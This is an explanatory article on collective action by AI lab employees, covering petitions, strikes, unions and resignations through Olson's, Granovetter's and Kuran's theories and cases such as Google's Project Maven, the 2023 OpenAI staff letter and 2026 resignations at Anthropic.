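# Collective action by AI lab employees under different political systems

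## What AI lab employees can do together, and why it is hard to start

Collective action by AI lab employees means two or more of them acting together to change what their employer or a government does. An AI lab is a company, or part of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2018, employees of such companies have signed petitions and open letters, refused work, resigned in protest and tried to form unions, mostly in the United States and Britain. They have usually objected to how fast or carelessly the company builds its models, or to how customers such as armies use them.

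This section is about researchers and engineers, and there are few of them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in all roles at the end of September 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). They have leverage because they are scarce. Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that "talent is one of our most important advantages", according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The people who label training data and moderate content, often for contractors and at low pay, have their own grievances but little of this leverage.

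Lab staff usually receive part of their pay in shares or options that become theirs only over several years (vesting), and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Cameron cited estimates that nearly every employee had become a millionaire on paper and that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the average above $40 million. The average is a poor guide to what a recent hire holds, because several hundred early employees hold more than $100 million each.

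Owning shares does not give staff control over company policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, the co-founders' own company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can choose the majority of the directors. Employees also receive a special class of stock, which carries votes only on certain matters.

Some of them also depend on their employer for the right to live in the country. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, counted 219 people approved to work for Anthropic on H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That number is small next to 5,300, but it excludes every other kind of work visa. An H-1B holder who loses their job has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, and the Trump administration has proposed ending that grace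 period.

### The forms of action

Staff have a range of things they can do together, listed here roughly from the cheapest for the participant to the most expensive.

| Form | What it asks of the employee | What pressure it puts on the employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal question | Asking managers, at a meeting or in a staff channel, to explain or reconsider a decision. The usual price is a little goodwill. | Managers have to answer in front of other staff. Outsiders may never hear of it. |
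| Petition | Signing a demand to management, which then knows the names. | Management learns how many people object, and has to reckon with a leak. |
| Open letter | Signing a public statement, under a name that officials and future employers can look up. | Bad publicity, and ammunition for journalists, customers and legislators. Work carries on as before. |
| Refusal of a task | Declining a particular project, at the risk of a poor review, a transfer or dismissal. | Delay to that project while managers look for someone willing. |
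| Research strike | Staying employed but stopping work that improves the company's main AI products. Dismissal and the loss of unvested shares become real possibilities. | Progress on new models slows while the company still pays its researchers and competitors keep going. |
| Strike | Stopping all work and going without pay. | Everything the strikers do stops, which may include keeping existing products running. |
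| Union | Months or years of organising, dues, and for the organisers a visible role. | Once the employer recognises the union, it faces a permanent counterpart that can call the other actions. |
| Joint resignation | Giving up the job, the unvested shares and, for some, the visa. | Permanent loss of the people and what they know, perhaps to a competitor. |

The order is only rough, because the risk of each action depends on how the employer and the state respond. Retaliation can mean a lost promotion, dismissal or lost equity, and in some countries a travel ban or prosecution. Signing an open letter carries little risk where nobody punishes it, but could be the most dangerous action on the list where the state does. Unions are also hard to place in the order. Joining one demands less on any given day than striking, but building one takes much longer, and most of its power depends on union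 recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or under legal order, that the union bargains for a group of staff.

Staff can use joint resignation only once, unlike the other actions. The threat to leave puts pressure on a company, but employees lose that leverage once they leave, and the colleagues who remain are probably the ones who objected least. Easier actions, such as signing a letter, can draw thousands of people because they require little of them, so an employer can infer little from a signature about whether the signer would ever stop work.

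AI lab employees may act together over pay in the broad sense, including salary, hours, shares and severance, or over safety and the use of the technology, such as more testing before a release or an end to a military contract. A researcher whom rival companies want to hire can often get a raise alone by mentioning another offer, and so needs colleagues less for that purpose than a teacher or a dockworker does. But no employee can negotiate a personal exemption from the risks of an unsafe model release, so lab staff need each other most on safety and use, where starting collective action is also hardest.

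### Why each person waits

The standard account of those obstacles comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a shared interest would act on it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that people in a large group will not, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal and how to reach it, because what they want is a public good. He defined a public good as one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from any of its members once some of them have it. A higher industry wage is a public good for the workers in that industry because they all receive it, including those who did nothing to win it.

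Olson makes his argument in words, but it can be written as an inequality. Let *b* be what success is worth to an employee, *p* the amount by which taking part raises the chance of success, and *c* the personal cost. The employee gains by joining only if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. As an invented example, suppose a more careful release policy is worth $100,000 to an engineer, and one more signature raises the chance of getting it by 1 in 10,000. Signing is then worth $10 to the engineer, and a slightly worse performance review costs more than that. Every colleague faces the same calculation. Because everyone shares the benefit but only those who take part bear the cost, each person does best by letting others act, which is known as the free-rider problem.

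Olson argues that one member's absence from a large organisation doesn't change anyone else's behaviour, so people have no reason to join on the grounds that if they hold back, everyone else will too. He compares this to a competitive market. All wheat farmers would gain if they all grew less and the price rose, but no farmer cuts output for that reason, because no other farmer would notice.

Olson allowed for exceptions. Small groups can act because each member's contribution is visible and makes a difference. Large groups can act under compulsion, such as taxes or mandatory union membership, or when members get a separate benefit that others do not. The exception for small groups may matter a good deal at AI labs. Five thousand employees are a large group, but the team that knows how to run a particular training process might number a few dozen, and its members would notice who did not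 take part.

It is less clear how well Olson's theory applies when the aim is safety. Taken at face value, it implies that collective action is even harder, because safer AI benefits everyone alive and the participants' own share is tiny. But people who resign over safety are mostly not acting for personal gain. Olson said in a footnote that the theory "is not particularly useful" for philanthropic and religious groups. He also doubted that conviction could sustain a large group, and pointed out that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even with patriotism to draw on. Both remarks seem right for lab staff. Conviction explains why some people make considerable personal sacrifices, but it gives little reason to expect thousands to do so for months.

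### Thresholds

Olson's free rider prefers to stay out however many others join. Many employees, though, would probably be happy to sign a letter alongside a thousand colleagues but would never sign it alone. A company can easily dismiss one signatory but can't dismiss a third of its researchers without doing itself ruinous harm, so the risk to each person falls as more sign. In Farrell's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015), the political scientist Michael Chwe distinguishes free riding from coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part if enough others do. Nobody taking part and everybody taking part are then both stable outcomes, and the difficulty is getting from the first to the second.

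In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how such a move can succeed or fail. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to outweigh the perceived drawbacks.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would end with one participant because nobody else would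 join a single rioter.

In general, if *r*(*t*) is the proportion of the group that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

In each round, people join if the current turnout meets their threshold, and the process stops when nobody new joins. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the condition for a complete cascade: at every level of turnout *L* below the full group, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or less. The altered crowd fails this condition at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

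Granovetter's riot example also applies to signing a letter. Suppose a hundred engineers receive a draft letter asking the company to delay a release. One will sign regardless, but the next most willing needs to see two names first, so the letter stays at one name. Management can truthfully report that only one employee out of a hundred objected, yet 99 of them would have signed if one more person had been willing to go second. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members wanted from what the group did.

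Thresholds depend partly on what people could lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than teachers with tenure would. An engineer on an H-1B visa with most of their shares unvested is in a similar position to the teacher without tenure, while a citizen who has already sold enough stock to retire can more safely go first. Visibility also matters, because someone who knows only what their own team thinks may wait for a signal that another team has already given.

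The example is deliberately fragile, and real groups may be less so. Macy and Evtushenko simulated the model but let people sometimes act before their threshold was met and sometimes fail to act after it was. This small amount of randomness removed most of the sensitivity to a single missing person, because eventually somebody joined early and filled the gap. The effect was stronger in larger groups. They also describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, so each member is willing to act once one other person has, but nobody goes first. A little randomness can supply the first mover here too. Neither the simulations nor Granovetter's original article tested the model empirically, so they show how willing people can fail to act, but not how often this happens in a company.

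### Hidden opinions and public counts

In Granovetter's model, people respond to what others do, not to what they think, which is often unknown. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference different from the one a person would register in a secret ballot. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) presents a model in which people choose a public position by weighing reputation and integrity. Reputation is the rewards and penalties that come with a position, which improve as more people hold it. Integrity is the discomfort of speaking against one's own convictions. People disregard their effect on the political outcome, since one voice among millions has almost none. Kuran thus accepts the free-rider argument but still finds a reason to speak up, because the relief of speaking honestly goes only to the person who speaks, while a new government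 affects everyone.

If many people are hiding the same opinion, a small event can set off a large change. When a few speak, the penalty for speaking falls and others follow. Kuran's main example is Iran. The CIA judged the Shah's position very secure 16 months before the monarchy fell, and even Khomeini privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the revolution would succeed. Kuran's later article *Now out of Never* applies the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who concealed their dislike of the system misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of an uprising.

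Both articles start from revolutions that happened, so they do not show how often silence hides discontent and how often it reflects contentment. When staff at an AI lab are quiet, they may be suppressing their worries to protect their chances of promotion, or they may think the company is doing well. Employees can also falsify their views in the other direction. In an office where colleagues admire concern about safety, some people will sign a letter they do not much believe in.

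An episode at Anthropic in September 2026 fits the pattern, at least loosely. A researcher resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Unlike after earlier resignations at AI labs, key staff who were staying publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). The resignation may have made it safer for them to speak, or they may never have hidden their opinion and now had an occasion to repeat it.

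In Chwe's account in Farrell, common knowledge moves people from private worry to joint action. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Someone deciding whether to go to a rally needs to know that others have heard of it and that those others also expect people to come. Chwe mentions a small test of the idea by the political scientist Eric Arias in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. A radio drama against violence towards women had no significant effect on listeners' attitudes when they heard it at home on a CD player. It did have an effect when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, where each listener knew the neighbours were hearing it too.

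Management may learn from a confidential staff survey that half the researchers are worried, while each researcher goes on feeling alone. A public count of signatures can make that worry common knowledge. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pacing the Frontier letter appeared in July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Any employee of those companies could see the number and know that colleagues saw it too. In Granovetter's terms, everyone whose threshold for signing was below 1,134 now had reason to sign.

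A low count of signatures becomes common knowledge too, and can persuade people that a cause is hopeless when it only lacked a few more early signers. Publishing names also shows the employer who signed. And not everyone who signs a letter is ready to stop work, because the threshold for a strike is surely higher. Organisers can reduce the first two problems by collecting names privately and publishing them only once there are enough. A proposal of May 2026 applied this idea to stopping work, with a conditional pledge that would bind researchers only if enough others made it.

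There are three main views on how much employees could achieve together if they did start. One is that they have real power over what labs do, because the companies cannot build their models without them. Another is that pay, competition between labs and the automation of research keep employees from using whatever power they have. The third is that it depends on the political system, because the state determines who can organise, speak or leave without punishment.

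## The view that employees have the power to change what labs do

People who hold this view argue that few people can train a leading AI model, and that a company that loses them cannot quickly replace them. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, argued in May 2026 that such a researcher is, for the moment, "an irreplaceable part of the most economically significant process in the world". He thinks that as long as legislators don't act, researchers' labour is one of the main ways to influence what the industry does.

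Organisers of a union at Google DeepMind's London office describe their own position similarly in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). They say the company is so worried about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years, and that the field may move too fast for new hires to catch up. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, asked Steinhorn to imagine a joint strike by the people who work on Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. She said those systems need continuous maintenance and the companies "cannot afford strikes", but added that no strike was close.

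The DeepMind organisers have also considered research strikes that managers would struggle to detect. According to Lovely, staff would hold back work likely to improve Gemini substantially but keep making minor updates. This could work because a manager can't easily tell whether a researcher is withholding a good idea or hasn't had one. But a strike puts no pressure on a company that doesn't know about it, so the organisers would have to announce the strike without revealing who was taking part.

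All of these people are trying to persuade others to join them, so they have reason to make the leverage sound large.

### Belfield's two sources of influence

The most careful statement of the view is *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). Belfield looked at campaigns between 2013 and 2019 by people who build and study AI, mostly in company and university labs in the United States and Europe, and asked why several had succeeded. The paper opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said that, because companies cannot find enough of them, "researchers individually have a lot of power".

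Belfield traces the successes to two things. One is expertise. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of specialists whose knowledge policymakers recognise and need, and who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should achieve. The scientists and strategists who shaped the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are an example. Belfield takes from the political science literature five conditions under which such a community tends to be persuasive:

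- The issue is uncertain and already on people's minds.
- The experts have access to decision-makers.
- They have respected data, and their goals fit what existing institutions already value.
- They get involved early, or while officials still treat the question as technical.
- They are credible and more united than their opponents.

He judged that AI researchers broadly met all five. For instance, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons, and researchers had helped put the subject on the agenda of United Nations talks, though the talks had not produced a ban.

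The other source is bargaining power, which in Belfield's account a side has when it can make failure to agree damaging for its opponent and can avoid or withstand the damage itself. Most of the factors he considered favoured employees. Software needs constant upkeep, so a company cannot keep selling from stock during a dispute as a manufacturer might. The work also needs rare skills, and a skeleton crew can't do it. High salaries suggested that demand for AI specialists exceeded supply, although estimates of how many existed ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. AI workers also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general. However, few AI workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after leaving.

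An expert can exert influence from outside the company but has to convince somebody, whereas a worker who refuses a task can prevail over a manager without convincing them. A boycott in April 2018 drew a little on both kinds of influence. Fifty researchers refused to collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

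Belfield picked his cases to illustrate the range of activism, so they can't show how often it works. He also wrote that it might stop working if the supply of specialists caught up with demand, or if a larger community, whose members had not all attended the same small conferences for years, became less united.

### What the public infers from people who stay

Another argument for stopping work concerns the public more than the employer. If researchers think their work might kill everyone, outsiders reasonably ask why they keep doing it. *Ebenezer Dukakis's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, reports that many people on social media ask this about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and others like him. An easy answer is that they don't believe their own warnings and are using them as advertising.

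Lab staff know about this suspicion. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added "This is not a marketing stunt", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). On this argument, researchers who warn of catastrophe weaken the warning if they go back to work the next day, and are easier to believe if they give up a well-paid job.

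The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges staff to quit, or to strike until their company moves its researchers from making models more capable to making them safe. The writer expects that a strike by a few expensive researchers would cause a media storm, and that firing them would look too bad for the company to do it. A commenter replied that strikers would lose their jobs. Another objection was that whoever fills a vacant post would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of modern AI, also argues for leaving. He tells researchers he trained that safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

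Coxon's post drew more than 170 million views in ten days, so a resignation can reach the public, but view counts don't measure how many readers changed their minds. Employees staying at a lab is also poor evidence that the lab is safe, even if the public treats it that way. Coxon described colleagues who thought the race would happen with or without them and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could. A resignation is a stronger signal when the person gives up more, so a millionaire with three job offers proves less by resigning than a recent hire does.

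### Google and Project Maven

Advocates of the view rely most on two cases, and in the earlier one the staff wanted restraint. In March 2018 Google's work on Project Maven became public. This was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and track vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Many of them thought this assurance was inadequate, because the military could easily use the technology for those purposes once it had it.

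Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, demanding that the company immediately cancel its Pentagon AI project, and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full letter. It had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers, when Shane and Wakabayashi reported on it in April in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The total later passed 4,000, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. In May about a dozen employees resigned in protest, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, which cites the news site Gizmodo.

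The signatories warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent", but they never threatened to leave. The resignations then showed that Google could lose staff over the contract. Google could manage without the dozen people who resigned, but managers couldn't know how many other signatories would be willing to leave once a dozen had gone. Google also depends on the goodwill of ordinary users, which in Belfield's view makes it easier to embarrass than a company such as Palantir, whose customers are mostly large organisations.

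About two months later, in June 2018, the company announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. According to TechRadar's *Human lives are already being lost*, the main commitments were that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons or surveillance, or deploy it where it was likely to cause harm. In October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract.

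The staff did not get everything they asked for. Google let the contract expire in 2019 instead of cancelling it, and its promise covered weapons rather than warfare technology more broadly. Greene had defended Maven itself on the grounds that it would not launch weapons. But management had defended the contract until staff objected and gave way soon afterwards, so staff pressure is by far the most likely explanation for the change. A small minority of Google's workforce achieved this without a strike.

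The Google staff's victory was a much smaller loss for the Pentagon, because Palantir took over the work. Lovely notes that Maven later became the channel through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in classified settings. The signatories had anticipated the objection that other companies would do the work, and wrote that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google". This is a good answer if the aim is to keep one's own company out of war, but it doesn't address the aim of keeping AI out of drone targeting.

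Google removed the pledge's clauses on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after adopting them. Hassabis, who had once told researchers how much power they had, was one of the two executives who announced the new policy. According to Lovely, he denied that the change was a compromise made to keep pursuing more general AI and cited geopolitical uncertainty. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026), although more than 600 employees had signed a letter against such work.

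Google wrote the principles, and nobody outside Google could enforce them. Staff could have defended them only by staying ready to protest for as long as the company might want to go back on them. Two Google employees saw this problem within months of the victory over Maven, when staff learned that the company was secretly building a censored search engine for China. In an email that Belfield quotes, they described organising against each new project as "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

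An appendix to Belfield's paper helps explain why employees had an easier task in 2018 than in 2026. It treats employees, management and the government as veto players, meaning all three have to agree before the status quo can change. In 2018 few prominent AI companies did weapons research for the US government, so employees who wanted to keep things that way only had to withhold their agreement. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed deals similar to Google's. Employees who object now want to change the status quo, and a refusal at one company can no longer preserve the situation of 2018. The fall from 4,000 signatures to 600 may also mean the community has become less united, as Belfield feared, though it could equally mean people are more afraid to sign.

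### The OpenAI staff letter

Staff at OpenAI won faster, and over a much bigger issue. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, left with him. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the reason was a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026).

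By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter to the board, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They wanted the board to appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men would run. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of that day. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had helped to remove Altman.

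The directors held out at first, but Altman was back five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His return came only about two days after the letter.

Microsoft made the threat credible. OpenAI's biggest investor, it had assured the staff that it had a position for every one of them, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. That offer removed most of the difficulty that Granovetter's model describes, because an employee who expects a job at Microsoft however many colleagues follow has little reason to wait and see who else signs. Microsoft had its own motives. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he worried about employees leaving en masse and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's AI company,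 or starting their own, according to Courthouse News.

Many of the signatories apparently did not want to move to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), summarising reporting by Business Insider, describes staff who found Microsoft slow and bureaucratic and stood to lose money by leaving for it. If so, they won with a threat they would rather not have carried out, as is fairly common in labour disputes. The directors would have had to risk the whole company to find out who was bluffing, and Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

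OpenAI's employees also had a lot of money at stake. They were in the middle of selling shares to Thrive Capital and possibly other investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the sale would almost certainly fail unless Altman returned. Loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and their own finances all gave employees reason to sign, so the letter can't show which would have been enough on its own. Some may also have signed out of fear. In a forum discussion, *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter, who admitted to having no data, suggested that nobody would want to be on the short list of people who hadn't asked for the boss back. With 747 names on the letter, only 23 employees hadn't signed, and Kuran's account of preference falsification predicts that some of the last to sign would have done so for this reason.

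Investors also wanted Altman back. At the trial, Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in the reinstatement. Nadella denied having demanded it and said that Microsoft had sought clarity from the board while preparing to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The episode doesn't show whether the employees could have beaten the board and the investors together, because they never had to oppose both.

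It is an awkward precedent for people who want staff to make AI safer. The board had used its power to remove a chief executive whom it considered resistant to oversight, and the staff overrode it. Even if the directors handled the dismissal badly, the result was less restraint on the company's management. In their letter, the signatories objected that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees would have to accept something close to that view to carry out a serious stoppage over safety.

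### Using the same leverage for safety

OpenAI's staff had a rich company ready to employ them all, a financial interest in winning and the support of investors. Staff who walked out to slow their lab down would probably have none of these, and investors would oppose them. Rival labs would hire them, but they would then be doing the same work for a competitor. Bengio invites them to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. That is a lot for a research institute, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of employing the staff of a company the size of Anthropic.

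The size of the demand matters too. Google could satisfy most of its critics by letting one contract expire, and OpenAI's directors could end the revolt by resigning and reinstating two people. A lab couldn't settle this way with staff who refuse to make models more capable until safety research catches up, because making models more capable is its business and the wait could last years. Narrower demands, such as a few months' delay or outside testing before a release, look more like the ones that succeeded, because a lab could agree to them and stay in business.

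Advocates could reply that a safety stoppage wouldn't need 97% of the staff, since the few dozen people who know how to run a crucial training process could halt it by themselves. That may be right, but neither case shows whether a small group can win when a great deal is at stake for the company. A minority won at Google when little was at stake, and nearly everyone signed at OpenAI, where the stakes were high.

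Lovely is confident in workers' leverage but sees roughly the same limit to it. He thinks AI workers can have much influence over whether their company takes on a Pentagon contract. He does not expect them to turn the companies away from what he sees as their main goal, building AI that makes human workers obsolete. He also expects the leverage to disappear once AI can do the researchers' own jobs, and he wants them to use it before then.

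## The view that pay, competition and automation stop employees acting

Sceptics doubt that lab staff will use their leverage in time. They may accept that labs depend on their researchers, but they think the researchers will never stop work together, because each has a lot of money to lose and expects somebody else to do the work anyway. Many researchers also believe they do more good by staying. And the labs want AI to do the research, which may weaken any threat to stop work.

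### Shares and share listings

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion units of other equity, as Cameron reported from its filings. The options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, so a typical option was worth about $94, and all the holdings together were worth more than $270 billion.

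This wealth discourages collective action by changing two terms in the inequality based on Olson's argument. Unvested shares raise the personal cost *c*, because an employee may forfeit them. Shares that an employee already owns are not at risk of forfeiture, but they lower *b*, the value of success, because a long delay would probably reduce the share price. Suppose an engineer values a year's delay at $100,000 and owns $5 million of shares, and the delay would cut the share price by a tenth. Winning would leave the engineer $400,000 worse off.

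Equity can be just as hard to turn down for people who want to give their money away. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, thinks there is a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's future. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he accepted equity anyway, at least for now. His reasons included donations, security, family and the freedom to choose later work. An employee who commented on the post said that Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity. An early employee who gives away $1 million of shares under this scheme sends $4 million to charity, so forfeiting unvested shares could cost the charity more money than it costs the donor.

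It is hard to say how much this sways people. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion had argued internally for measures that would cost the company money, and could not remember thinking about equity while doing so. The employee thought friends, status and being in the know were much stronger sources of bias. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, which is true but doesn't show that equity influenced this employee. Anthropic's management seems to take the problem seriously. It asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*), though they can presumably guess the right answer.

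Staff have also passed up chances to reduce their stake. In April 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $350 billion, and many kept theirs although investors wanted to buy more, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026). Keeping the shares was the right financial decision, since the company was worth at least three times as much by November, but it meant these employees entered the autumn with more to lose from a slowdown.

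### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026, when he resigned and published his letter to his colleagues. In it he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for being vague about what worried him. The same month, the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because it had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and she explained her reasons in a New York Times essay.

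Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still has equity in OpenAI. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would in the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

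In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan read this as a call to follow him out, but it could also be read as a call to stay and make demands.

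Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as intended), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

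All three wrote as current employees. If someone keeps working despite putting the chance of extinction above one in ten, more news about risk seems unlikely to make them stop. Marks's remark about seniority fits the idea that equity keeps people from leaving, because senior staff usually have the most shares. But senior staff also have the most influence over what the company does, so they have the best reason to think that staying is useful.

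### What a resignation costs the colleagues who remain

Coxon's post reached the public but gave him no leverage over Anthropic. Before resigning, he could have offered to stay in return for a change. Afterwards he had nothing to offer, and Anthropic could advertise his job. Even before he resigned, one researcher's threat to leave such a large company would probably not have achieved much. Someone who resigns alone gives up about as much as someone who resigns together with hundreds of others, but puts far less pressure on the company.

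Departures can also remove the people most likely to start something. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, only one person has a threshold of 0, meaning they will act before anyone else does. If that person leaves, none of the other 99 will act. Labs may be losing their first movers this way. Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon left two companies over seven months with different complaints, and never made a joint demand.

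Colleagues might instead follow someone who resigns. At Anthropic, they joined Coxon in speaking out but did not leave, which suggests that his departure made it easier to say alarming things but did little to make it easier to stop work.

### Why worried researchers stay

If a worried researcher leaves and a less worried one takes the post, the lab loses little research but some of its caution. The industry loses almost nothing if the researcher joins a rival lab, but Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. In that case, Anthropic may hire a replacement from a competitor, which then has to hire in turn, until someone new enters the field. The industry's total loss is the difference between an experienced researcher and a newcomer, plus some delay at each company.

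That difference may be shrinking. A commenter on the forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* estimated that fewer than a few thousand people had ever had access to the large computing clusters on which researchers learn this work, but expected market demand to lead tens of thousands more to learn it.

Competition between labs gives people another reason to carry on. Marks attributes AI developers' behaviour to commercial incentives and to their belief that they are racing less responsible companies. Coxon thought this belief could go too far, and described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The belief has also shaped company policy. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment to act unilaterally under its own safety policy, according to The Next Web. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's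 listing documents that it will not slow down on its own. Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

So even a successful walkout at one lab might only hand the lead to another. The forum post adds that staff could make a pause harder. If a lab stopped work on more capable models, the researchers who build them might be angry enough to take their knowledge to a competitor. The backlash could be as large as the one over Altman's dismissal. The post recommends preparing for this by giving staff early warning, other projects or even several years of paid leave. A commenter suggests paying them mainly in money that keeps its value if the company pauses.

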